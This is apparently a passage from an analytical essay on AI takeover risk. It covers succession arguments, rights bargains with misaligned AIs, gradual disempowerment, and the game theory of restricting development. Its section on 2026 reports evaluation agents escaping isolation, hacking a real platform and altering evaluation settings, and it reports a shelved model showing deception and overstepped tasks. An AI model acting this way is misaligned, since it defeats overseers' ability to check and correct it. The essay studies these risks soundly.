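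The other results are less well supported. The evidence for agency comes largely from programming and other technical tasks, and the persuasion studies took place under controlled conditions that may not resemble ordinary life. The only study of goal misgeneralisation may have detected inconsistent behaviour instead. One study of autonomous replication found that models could copy themselves, while another found that they fell short at the necessary subtasks. Neither showed a model keeping its copies running on its own despite realistic obstacles.

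Situational awareness is the only property that, on balance, the evidence suggested models lack. Models failed the tests in the study with the best ratings of all 25 assessments. Some positive results may come from memory, because a model can recognise a published test question without understanding that someone is testing it.

The rating method is open to doubt. The three raters agreed unanimously on only 60 per cent of the scores, although they rarely clashed outright. Almost four-fifths of the individual ratings were "proceed with caution", so "weakly plausible" was close to the default for any study with a positive finding. The authors also chose influential studies, which tend to have striking results. They argue that this makes their cautious verdict more convincing, since even a favourable selection produced no stronger one. But it also makes the count of 20 assessments for and five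 against weak evidence of how models usually behave.

More basically, no study received a "reasonable" rating for external validity. Perhaps no study of the most dangerous properties could responsibly achieve one, because a fully realistic test of whether an AI can escape human control would risk letting it escape. The review also covers only systems available up to mid-2025, which were well behind the best models by December 2026. Uuk and colleagues warn against treating their findings as an upper limit on the risk.

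### Two events in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. In its own account, which thezvi quoted in *AI #195* in November, OpenAI said that five agents also got into its research computers and changed evaluation settings.

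The attack was on a real company, so the doubts about artificial scenarios apply to it much less. It also makes the verdict on situational awareness look out of date, since agents that try to find out how a test is scored evidently know they are being tested. Perri 6's doubts about collective action by machines look weaker too. The isolation meant to limit the agents' access failed, which is a problem for anyone who relies on restricting access to keep capable systems from becoming powerful.

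The agents' goals are just as important. They apparently sought access because it would help with their task, as instrumental convergence would lead one to expect. Nothing in METR's account suggests that they sought lasting power over people, so the incident supports Thorstad's weaker claims about the pursuit of power but not the catastrophic one. They were also in an evaluation of hacking. It would have been more alarming if agents doing a company's accounts had broken into another firm. Still, changing an evaluation's settings interferes with people's ability to check what AI systems do, and a system can do that without seeking lasting power.

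The other event went better. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

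Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly cite this as a case of an institution keeping a capable system from getting power. But a single company made the decision voluntarily, and the decision depended on the model behaving as badly in tests as it would have in use. A model that recognised the tests, as the agents in July evidently did, might behave better in them than it would afterwards.

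## Ceding control by choice, by bargain or by drift

People could give AI systems decisive power because they think the machines deserve it, because they expect a favorable bargain in return, or without ever deciding to. The first two routes have a few committed defenders. Hardly anyone wants to hand over power without deciding to, but this route needs the least planning and may be the most likely.

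### Worthy successors

The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children" and was content for them to inherit the world. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, has urged people to prepare for succession to AI rather than resist it. The Cosmists in de Garis's paper argue that human preoccupations look pathetic given that humans live for about 80 years in a universe that is billions of years old and has a trillion trillion stars.

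Sotala and Yampolskiy report two blunter versions. De Garis suggested that the survival of one planet's inhabitants is irrelevant on a cosmic scale, and that it would be better for AGIs to replace humanity because they would be more intelligent in every way. The philosopher Eric Dietrich argued that human extinction wouldn't matter as long as the machines kept only humanity's good side. He pointed out that people harm other species, and he thought they had evolved to harm each other too, through child abuse, sexism, rape and racism.

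De Garis's version needs three premises: machines will be more intelligent than people, more intelligent beings are more valuable, and it is good for more valuable beings to replace less valuable ones.

Hardly anyone accepts the premise that greater intelligence means greater value when it is applied to people. Hospitals, for example, don't treat the most intelligent patients first. And if the orthogonality thesis is right, a very intelligent being could devote itself to something worthless, such as counting grains of sand.

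The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied that a civilisation of highly intelligent machines might not be conscious. It might also lack humour, love, art, friendship, sport and most other things people value for their own sake. People care about these things because of dispositions that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and a future civilisation might have no use for any of them.

Nobody knows how to check whether a machine is conscious, which is a problem for a Cosmist who might answer that people should simply build conscious machines with a sense of humour. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, note that some theories tie consciousness to flows of information, others to quantum effects in living brains, and others to the body's relationship with the world. Anyone who handed the world over to machines would be making an irreversible decision without knowing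 whether the machines were conscious.

The premise about replacement is also weak, because even if machines were more valuable than people, a universe with a trillion trillion stars has room for both. If humanity is irrelevant because it is small compared with the universe, an artilect as big as an asteroid is hardly more relevant. The problem with Dietrich's argument is that cruelty is bad because of what it does to its victims, and extinction would kill them too. Anyone who could build machines with only humanity's good side could presumably also get those machines to protect people from each other.

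The Terrans object that the Cosmists would gamble with other people's lives without their consent, and roughly half of de Garis's listeners voted against the project. Governments also impose risks on people who object, for example by building nuclear power stations, but voters can replace the government and a later government can close the power station. Nobody could reverse a succession. The objection shows that no company or country has the right to bring about succession for everyone else, but not that succession would be a bad outcome.

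### Living under the same law

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about what AI systems will want. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compared choosing which robots to build to choosing a country to live in. Someone who had to emigrate would look for useful work, cheap goods and protection from theft and violence, and wouldn't seek out a nation of short, stupid, sickly people or study surveys of its values. Hanson therefore wanted capable, law-abiding robots that get what they want through trade.

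Hanson compared humans in a future with vastly more capable robots to pensioners choosing where to retire, because they would have few skills to sell and would live off their property. If the robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves and with humans, he expected even a small share of a vastly richer economy to pay for a comfortable life.

Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a similar analogy, in which young workers could band together and take the savings of the old but don't. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because the young expect to grow old, many of them love their parents, and pensioners vote. AI systems will never become human and may not love humans.

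Under a sceptic's test in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a stronger party gains by taking people's property if it is worth more than the cost of stealing it plus whatever its owners would have produced with it. The author nevertheless moved some way towards Hanson's view. Guive's *The case for AI property rights* supports this move by arguing that property is secure because everyone expects everyone else to respect it. AIs that robbed humans living entirely off their property would weaken the rule that protected the AIs' own possessions.

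When the Portuguese Inquisition expropriated one group, it damaged property rights more widely, as Guive would expect, but that didn't deter it. Salib and Goldstein quote an account of how it seized the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business in Portugal because they couldn't recover loans from a debtor in the Inquisition's prisons. AIs might also find it easy to distinguish human property from their own.

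A law-abiding AI could also do harm. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that AIs much cleverer than people could sell them addictive substances or talk them into a series of legal trades that left them with almost nothing.

Hanson's proposal also doesn't avoid the problem of alignment. One of his readers pointed out that if engineers can make robots value obedience to the law, they can presumably give them other values too. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* argues that shared aims would be far better than trade, at least in principle. You benefit from trading with the world economy, but you would benefit much more if everyone in it wanted above all to please you. Law is therefore best understood as a fallback in case alignment only partly succeeds.

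### Rights for misaligned AIs

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, start from that case. They imagine an AGI whose goals overlap only partly with its owner's. The owner has a strong reason to shut it down or reprogram it, because an AI whose goals overlapped by 80 per cent would be worth much more to the owner than one at 40 per cent. The AI has a strong reason to resist. They model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither attacked. The AI's payoff comes first in each pair below.

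| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Granting the AI a right not to be deleted might not help, because humans lose whatever the AI gains from that right. With the payoffs above, humans could give up 1,500 of their 5,000 and keep the peace. But if a successful attack were worth 3,999, no transfer would work. The AI would need at least 1,000 to make obedience as good as fighting. That would leave humans with 2,999, which is less than they would get by leaving the AI alone. The AI would then have a reason to attack.

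Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs rights that companies already have, to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could invent a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. In their model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking.

Their calculation treats distant trades as being as valuable as immediate ones. They say that discounting the future would generally just raise the number of trades needed, but this is true only if the discount is small. If each trade carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of being the last, the expected value of trading forever is 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, and attacking is better. An AI that saw a 5 per cent chance each year of the arrangement collapsing would need annual gains from trade worth at least 5 per cent of what it could seize.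 Gains that large might be possible in a large economy, but the AI would have to trust that humans wouldn't repeal its rights.

Peace isn't guaranteed even when it would benefit both sides, because a side that expects an attack still does best by attacking. Salib and Goldstein hope that legal rights would signal peaceful intentions. They cite evidence that trade discourages violence among humans, including less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other. However, neither side in those cities was vastly more capable than the other.

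The balance of power also determines how good a deal humans can get. In one example, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would be better off with any peace that gives them more than that. If the AI were instead 95 per cent sure to win and the war would destroy only 2 per cent, it could expect 93.1 per cent from fighting, and humans could keep at most 6.9 per cent by agreement. If the AI were certain to win and the war destroyed nothing, humans could keep nothing by agreement.

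Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails against an AI that powerful. To keep AIs from becoming so powerful, they would deny them the right to improve or copy themselves freely, require them to disclose how they use their computing power, and perhaps build a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. Their bargain therefore depends on some restriction of AI, and on humans remaining strong enough to enforce it.

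### The wages of horses

The bargain also works only if humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Alice, a tax lawyer, earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty would take an hour and charge $300. Alice should hire Betty, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI whose goal was to find as many prime numbers as possible might pay people to look after its servers and use its scarce computing power to find primes.

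The principle shows that people could find work at some wage, but that wage may be too low to live on. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900* quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark on England's working horses. Their number peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the railways had taken over long-distance haulage, because horses still ploughed fields, worked in mines and pulled carts over short distances. After the internal combustion engine arrived, the number fell to fewer than two million by 1924. Clark observed that there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but it was too low to pay for the horse's feed.

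The same could happen to people. Suppose an AI can do an hour of human work with 50 cents' worth of chips and electricity. It won't pay a person more than 50 cents for that hour, so ten hours' work would earn at most $5. If food and shelter cost $10 a day, the worker can't survive, even though the theory of comparative advantage is correct.

Scarcity keeps wages up in Salib and Goldstein's account. If AIs are short of chips, which people don't need to live, then people who save them even a little computing power could earn a great deal. But if AIs are short of energy, which people do need, they gain by letting humans starve. Salib and Goldstein expect more powerful AIs to solve energy shortages, perhaps with fusion. Those AIs might solve chip shortages too, and cheap chips would lower the most that an AI would pay a human.

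Unlike Clark's horses, humans own property, and they could live on the income from it after machines replaced their labour. But once human labour is nearly worthless, comparative advantage no longer gives AIs much reason to keep the peace, and people depend on the law continuing to protect their property. Even Moravec, who was enthusiastic about machine successors, expected more efficient robots to squeeze humans out of existence unless governments taxed the robots' output to support people.

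### Gradual disempowerment

Power can pass to AI without anyone admiring it or signing an agreement. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control passively, through many small and sensible decisions, even if every AI system followed its instructions.

They start by asking why economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other, less obvious reason is that these systems have always needed people to work, think and fight, so they have had to keep enough people alive, skilled and reasonably cooperative. AI could remove this need for people.

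Work would probably change first. AI systems can run without rest, are easy to copy, and don't have to be paid a minimum wage. At first they would do tasks, and later choose suppliers, staff and investments. A firm that insisted on human approval for every decision would be slower than its rivals and might go out of business. Young people and employers would also have less reason to invest in skills that a machine might soon have, which would make the machines still more necessary.

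This matters for control because most people get their economic influence from wages. Shops sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and people have money mainly because somebody needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour has received about 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output.

Cultural ideas used to need human hosts, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and repeat ideas, so a harmful idea might spread even if its followers are no longer healthy enough to pass it on. An early and mostly harmless example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training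 data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company.

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-funded state to *rentier states*, which rely on income such as oil revenue and can therefore be less responsive to their citizens. But an oil-rich dictator still needs human police, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems ran the police and surveillance, a dictator could rule without the consent of human officers.

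The three changes reinforce each other, and fixing one can make another worse. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a basic income. People can buy things again, but they now rely on state payments to live, and the state no longer needs their taxes.

The outcome might look like success for a long time. If the economy grew tenfold while people's share of its spending fell from nearly all to a fifth, people would be about twice as rich but would direct only a fifth of economic activity. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. In *absolute* disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

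### Would voters and owners stay in charge?

People could keep their votes and shares throughout, and these are worth more than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democratic governments look after them carefully because they vote. Norway remained a democracy after becoming rich from oil, but it had democratic institutions before it found the oil and still needs Norwegians to run the country, so it only partly tests whether votes protect people whose work is no longer needed.

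Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems to tell them what laws to pass, how to write them and even what existing laws meant. Votes also count only if somebody enforces the result. When a president refuses to leave office, soldiers and officials have to decide whom to obey. If AI systems held those jobs, the outcome would depend on how their developers had trained them. An AI army that reliably obeyed the constitution would be safer than many human armies, but the president might have chosen how it was trained.

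Owners have a similar problem. Shareholders can dismiss a firm's managers, human or artificial, but they need independent information to do it well, as the owners of the AI-run insurance firm do. An owner who slows the firm down to get that information may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that stories of gradual disempowerment treat society as passive, with little resistance and only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička expects people to respond to what they *think* AI is about to do, much as depositors who believe a sound bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Protest, regulation or open conflict could therefore change the course of events long before AI could run a country.

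This is a good criticism of any claim that drift is inevitable, but it is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that companies that profit from AI would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Resistance also gets harder with time. A strike, for example, works while employers need the strikers, but they may no longer need them by the time disempowerment is obvious. If Jedlička is right that people will react early, that is the best reason for optimism.

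The share of Anthropic's research that AI did with little supervision rose sharply during 2026, which shows that delegation can grow quickly. But AI companies are the most likely places for this to happen, and their staff still set the aims and can change course, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. To find out whether society as a whole is losing control, Kulveit and colleagues would track AI's share of national output and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. A rise in either would show where to check whether people could still reverse a decision, but it wouldn't prove that they had lost control.

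### Which form does the argument need?

Deliberate succession would make premise 4 true, but only because people had decided to give control away, so it wouldn't be evidence that machines' power alone leads to loss of control. Under a bargain, people could no longer direct or correct the AIs they traded with, but they might control their own property and politics for as long as the deal lasted.

The premise therefore depends on either an active takeover or drift. Drift helps the argument because it doesn't require AI systems to have bad goals. It also weakens the link with the earlier premises, since employers would replace people with machines that were only as good as them but cheaper. But drift leads to loss of control only if people fail to build institutions that can still direct and correct the machines when nobody needs human work, so the conclusion is less certain than premise 4 suggests.

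Drift can result from people's choices even when nobody chooses the outcome. Suppose each of 100 firms can gain 5 by handing its decisions to AI, but each firm that does so weakens the institutions they all rely on, which reduces every firm's payoff by 0.1, including its own. A firm is then always 4.9 better off if it delegates. But when all of them delegate, each gains 5 and loses 10, so all of them would vote for a rule against it.

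The historian Alex Roland, whom Jedlička cites, compares inventing a technology to opening a door that people can then decide whether to walk through. In drift, different people make thousands of such decisions. A society that can see where these decisions lead, and can still agree on a rule, chooses drift if it makes no rule. It loses that choice once its police, courts and food supply depend on systems it can't safely switch off, and perhaps nobody will notice when that happens.

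## The case for restricting development and the case against

A rule to prevent drift or an active takeover would have to be in place while people could still enforce it. Governments would therefore have to limit advanced AI before anyone knew how dangerous it was, and give up some benefits, such as faster medical research. Supporters of restriction think the possible harm is serious enough to justify this.

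### Harm that nobody could undo or pay for

Wrongly restricting advanced AI is easier to correct than wrongly allowing it. A government that holds it up for five years and then learns that it would have been safe can lift the restriction and get most of the benefits five years late. If the government allows a system that people can't control, it may never get to make another decision. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) accepts that people may one day want to build machines that are less like tools and more like wise benefactors. But he thinks humanity as a whole should make such an irreversible choice deliberately, once it has the science and institutions to do so safely. At present, companies and countries are making it by default as they race each other.

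Most of the people a catastrophe would harm have no say in AI development and no share of the profits. Economists call such harm to outsiders an *externality*. Bengio compares AI companies to fossil-fuel companies and to drug makers before strict regulation, when thalidomide caused severe birth defects. The temptation to take such risks is larger for AI companies, which Aguirre thinks hope to capture a significant part of the world's $100 trillion annual output.

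Governments often deal with externalities through the courts. A drug company that expects to compensate its victims has a good reason to test its drugs. But no court could award damages after a catastrophe that killed everyone, and no company could pay for one that killed a tenth of humanity. An effective rule therefore has to apply before the harm happens.

The Terrans' objection to gambling with other people's lives without their consent applies even to developers who judge the risk correctly. However, a patient who dies waiting for a cure wouldn't have consented to a ban either. The lack of consent is a good reason for the public to decide, but it isn't a reason to favor either development or a ban.

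Three law professors, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI. They begin with the precautionary principle, best known from environmental law, under which a lack of scientific certainty doesn't justify delaying prevention where delay could lead to serious and irreversible harm. They argue that this is a general principle of international law, and they combine it with the human right to life, which they take to require states to protect people from threats to their lives. Experts disagree about the probability that AI will cause human extinction but generally accept that it is above zero, which Druzin and colleagues consider enough to create the duty. They point out that neither the EU's AI Act nor the Council of Europe's treaty on AI deals directly with extinction.

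Lawyers still dispute the exact content of the precautionary principle, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge. "Above zero" is a very low threshold, and banning a technology that could save lives might also do irreversible harm. Their argument is a good answer to governments that want to wait for certainty, but it doesn't show that a ban is necessary, because a state might meet its duty with compulsory safety tests.

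### Why developers don't hold back alone

Developers often say that they would slow down if their rivals did. A simple game shows when this is true.

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to build a dangerous system. If only one builds, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both build, they get 4 each, and if neither builds, they get 5 each. If either builds, there is a probability p of a catastrophe in which each loses 100, so each loses 100p on average. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

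| Chance of catastrophe | A's choice | B builds | B refrains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | A builds | 2 / 2 | 8 / −2 |
| 2% | A refrains | −2 / 8 | 5 / 5 |
| 10% | A builds | −6 / −6 | 0 / −10 |
| 10% | A refrains | −10 / 0 | 5 / 5 |

At 2 per cent, A does better by building whether or not B builds, and the same is true of B. So they both build and get 2 each, although they could have had 5 each if neither had built. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to refrain won't solve it, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

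At 10 per cent, A does best to refrain if B refrains, since A now gains nothing by building alone. But if B builds, A should build too, because holding back would not make the catastrophe less likely. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. The game becomes a stag hunt above 5 per cent, the point at which building alone and refraining together have the same payoff for A.

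In the stag hunt, an agreement can hold without punishment as long as each side trusts the other. The trust needed is easy to calculate. If A thinks B will refrain with probability q, A should refrain when

q > 4 / (100p − 1)

At a 10 per cent risk, A needs to be only 44 per cent confident that B will stop, but at 6 per cent this rises to 80 per cent. Verification therefore matters even between developers who both want to stop, and it matters most when the risk is barely high enough to make them want to.

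Developers A and B also need similar beliefs about the risk. If A puts it at 10 per cent and B at 2 per cent, B will build anyway. A will then build too, despite expecting the result to be terrible, so the less worried developer in effect decides for both. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the philosopher's views, Ord thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence. People now have to extrapolate to see the danger, but he expects it to become visible in the capabilities of systems that exist by then.

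The payoffs in this game are invented, and the real ones are in dispute. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a similar game in which the change comes at

p = W / (W + D)

where W is how good winning would be and D how bad a catastrophe would be, both compared with nobody building. If a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the two sides can cooperate once the risk exceeds 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent is enough. One reader objected that a leader might value winning very highly because superintelligence could save that leader from ageing and death.

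Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also reject the prisoner's dilemma framing. They observe that advocates of a US race assume superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. If so, a race could provoke a war between great powers and make loss of control more likely. Despite its title, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a compatible conclusion. In its model, countries tend to speed up while the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. Once the risk is greater, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. The disagreement is mostly about how large the risk is.

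*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race between two countries in which one may be ahead. It assumes that racing to victory carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. Suppose the countries are evenly matched, the winner takes all and there is little technical uncertainty. Under its formulas, a country then does best to pause if its rival pauses, provided a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If a catastrophe is at least about 8.9 times as bad, the country does best to pause even if its rival races. A country that is well ahead may want to pause while the other keeps racing for a small chance of victory.

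These thresholds are probably too low, because in the model a country that pauses can still win, slowly and with no risk, which a country under a real moratorium could not do. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly recognise the cost of losing control, and cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. The Trump administration revoked that order, so official concern can also fall.

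### Growth, longer lives and extinction

Economists have tried to calculate how much risk the benefits of AI could justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) imagined an AI that raises economic growth to a rate g but brings a yearly probability δ of human extinction. Let v be the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in a year. People should keep using the AI as long as

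δ × v ≤ g

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v, the ratio of the two, is roughly 6. Growth of 10 per cent a year would therefore justify a yearly extinction risk of up to about 1.7 per cent.

As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. With g at 10 per cent and δ at 1 per cent, they should stop when v reaches 10. How soon this happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People should then run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, and every doubling of consumption halves the distance to it. People should then stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57 per cent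 richer and have taken a total extinction risk of 4 per cent. If δ is 2 per cent, they should never start the AI, whether γ is 1 or 2.

In Jones's second model, AI poses a one-time risk of extinction at launch. It may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
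| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, but longer lives justify a lot, because the model discounts the future at 1 per cent a year plus the death rate. Halving a death rate of 1 per cent cuts the total discount rate from 2 to 1.5 per cent, which makes the future worth a third more. This gain alone would justify a 25 per cent chance of losing everything.

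Caring more about the future can either raise or lower the highest acceptable risk. With much less discounting, infinite consumption and γ at 2, that risk falls to 3.1 per cent if AI doesn't lengthen lives but rises to 91 per cent if it does.

The high figures depend on assuming that the only options are to launch now or never. Jones accepts that it may be better to wait while safety research lowers the risk. The figures also depend on attributing all of the gain in lifespan to this one AI. Aguirre expects less autonomous or less general AI tools to transform medicine without the dangers of AGI. If he is right, much of the benefit is available without taking that risk. Growth would also continue without advanced AI, and Houlden, extending Jones's work, found that allowing for this weakens the case for accepting high risks.

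Other models estimate how much people should give up to remove the risk while keeping the growth. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner considered an extinction risk that rises over time but never exceeds one in a million. They found that a benevolent planner would still give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid it, especially if the planner was patient and growth was fast.

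Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, used more familiar numbers. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Allowing for spending that fails to reduce the risk, Jones found that the best amount to spend was 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years in his central case, and at least 1 per cent in most others. By comparison, the United States lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP in its response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. Jones's estimates exclude the value of future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending against catastrophes.

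Spending on safety isn't restriction, but a reduction in risk can be valued the same way in both cases. If a year's delay lowered the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would be worth $10,000 to each American, or about 12 per cent of GDP per head. Economic analysis can't establish whether a delay would lower the risk that much, because that depends on AI. Jones described the yearly risks in his first model as "completely made up".

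### What a delay would cost

The best case against a long delay comes from Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to draw attention to the danger. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he points out that about 170,000 people die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation but would also be in danger without it.

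Suppose that people alive today have 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that it kills everyone instead, launching it immediately raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

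Life expectancy is a poor guide to such extreme gambles. A 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 more years averages 42 years, but few healthy people would accept a 97 per cent chance of dying tomorrow to get it. Bostrom's fuller models account for this caution and for safety research that makes a later launch less dangerous. In most of them, the best delay is still no more than a few years. Under many assumptions, he favours developing AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it.

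Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. If future generations matter too, a much longer delay can be worthwhile, as he argued in 2003. But even for people alive today, a delay may save more lives than it loses. About 62 million people die each year, nearly 0.8 per cent of the world's population. If a launch today had a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone and would otherwise stop all these deaths, waiting a year would lose the lives of about 0.6 per cent of people on average. The delay would therefore save lives overall if it cut the risk by more than 0.6 percentage points. A year of serious work on alignment could plausibly do that, but a year of waiting without such work probably couldn't.

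Bengio would accept a somewhat later cure for cancer if the delay gave people time to learn how to control the risks. Häggström goes further in *Full speed ahead*, calling the case for acceleration that he finds in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

A pause could also make AI more dangerous, as Bostrom warns. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes one way this could happen. During a pause, people keep using the latest model, with whatever dangers it has. Developers meanwhile accumulate chips, so when they resume they move through the later, more dangerous stages faster, which reduces exposure to those dangers. In the paper's example, a pause lowers the total risk if it starts before month 12.8 and raises it if it starts later, when the model in use is already very capable. The formula behind this result omits what researchers learn about safety during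 the pause, which is the main reason to pause.

### Power and rivals

Some opponents worry about who would enforce restrictions. A government that decides who may build advanced AI could favour well-connected companies or exempt its own army. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Roussel and colleagues quote, warned that a one-sided moratorium would "empower bureaucracies".

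Supporters reply that a race concentrates power anyway. Bengio expects that very few organisations will be able to afford to train the most advanced systems, and he thinks this will make them immensely powerful. Aguirre fears that a handful of giant companies could absorb much of the economy and then either take over governments or fall under their control. Bengio would require such companies to give independent scientists and civil society seats on their boards. This might restrain the companies but would do little to restrain a government. The objection is therefore strong against a licence that only a few firms or agencies can get, but weaker against a limit that also binds the state enforcing it.

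Pethokoukis also thought a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose head announced in September 2025 that it planned to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculated how quickly a leader would lose its advantage by stopping. In his example, the follower is six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower soon has less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up. The leader would therefore keep some of its lead through a short pause, but not a long one. Some domestic limits made the world less safe in this model. They lowered the leader's own risk of causing a catastrophe, but they let a racing follower catch up just when the systems were most dangerous.

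Bengio replies that an uncontrolled superintelligence wouldn't respect borders, so China has as much reason as the United States to prevent one. This is a good argument for an agreement, but it doesn't help a country that stops alone. In Gan's model, both countries gain from a joint pause, but the pause can hold only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains.

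### Is the evidence good enough?

Another objection is that the case for restriction is a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of hell is infinitely bad. If a large enough disaster could justify any precaution, however unlikely the disaster, people would have to take precautions against almost everything.

Bengio answers that the probabilities aren't tiny. In the survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Those estimates are far too high for the argument to count as a Pascal's wager, but they only summarize the opinions of researchers whose forecasts of full automation contradicted each other. Experiments on AI systems don't yet give a probability either.

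Bengio wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about, while Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who predict an intelligence explosion. Each standard makes sense for a different decision. Compulsory safety tests cost little, so even a 1 per cent risk would justify them if they worked reasonably well. A permanent worldwide ban might deprive billions of people of much longer lives. Its supporters would have to show that the risk is high and that further research wouldn't reduce it, because if research would reduce it, a temporary ban would be enough.

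### Who wants restriction?

Very few people defend a complete ban with no end date. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. According to Bostrom, even they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

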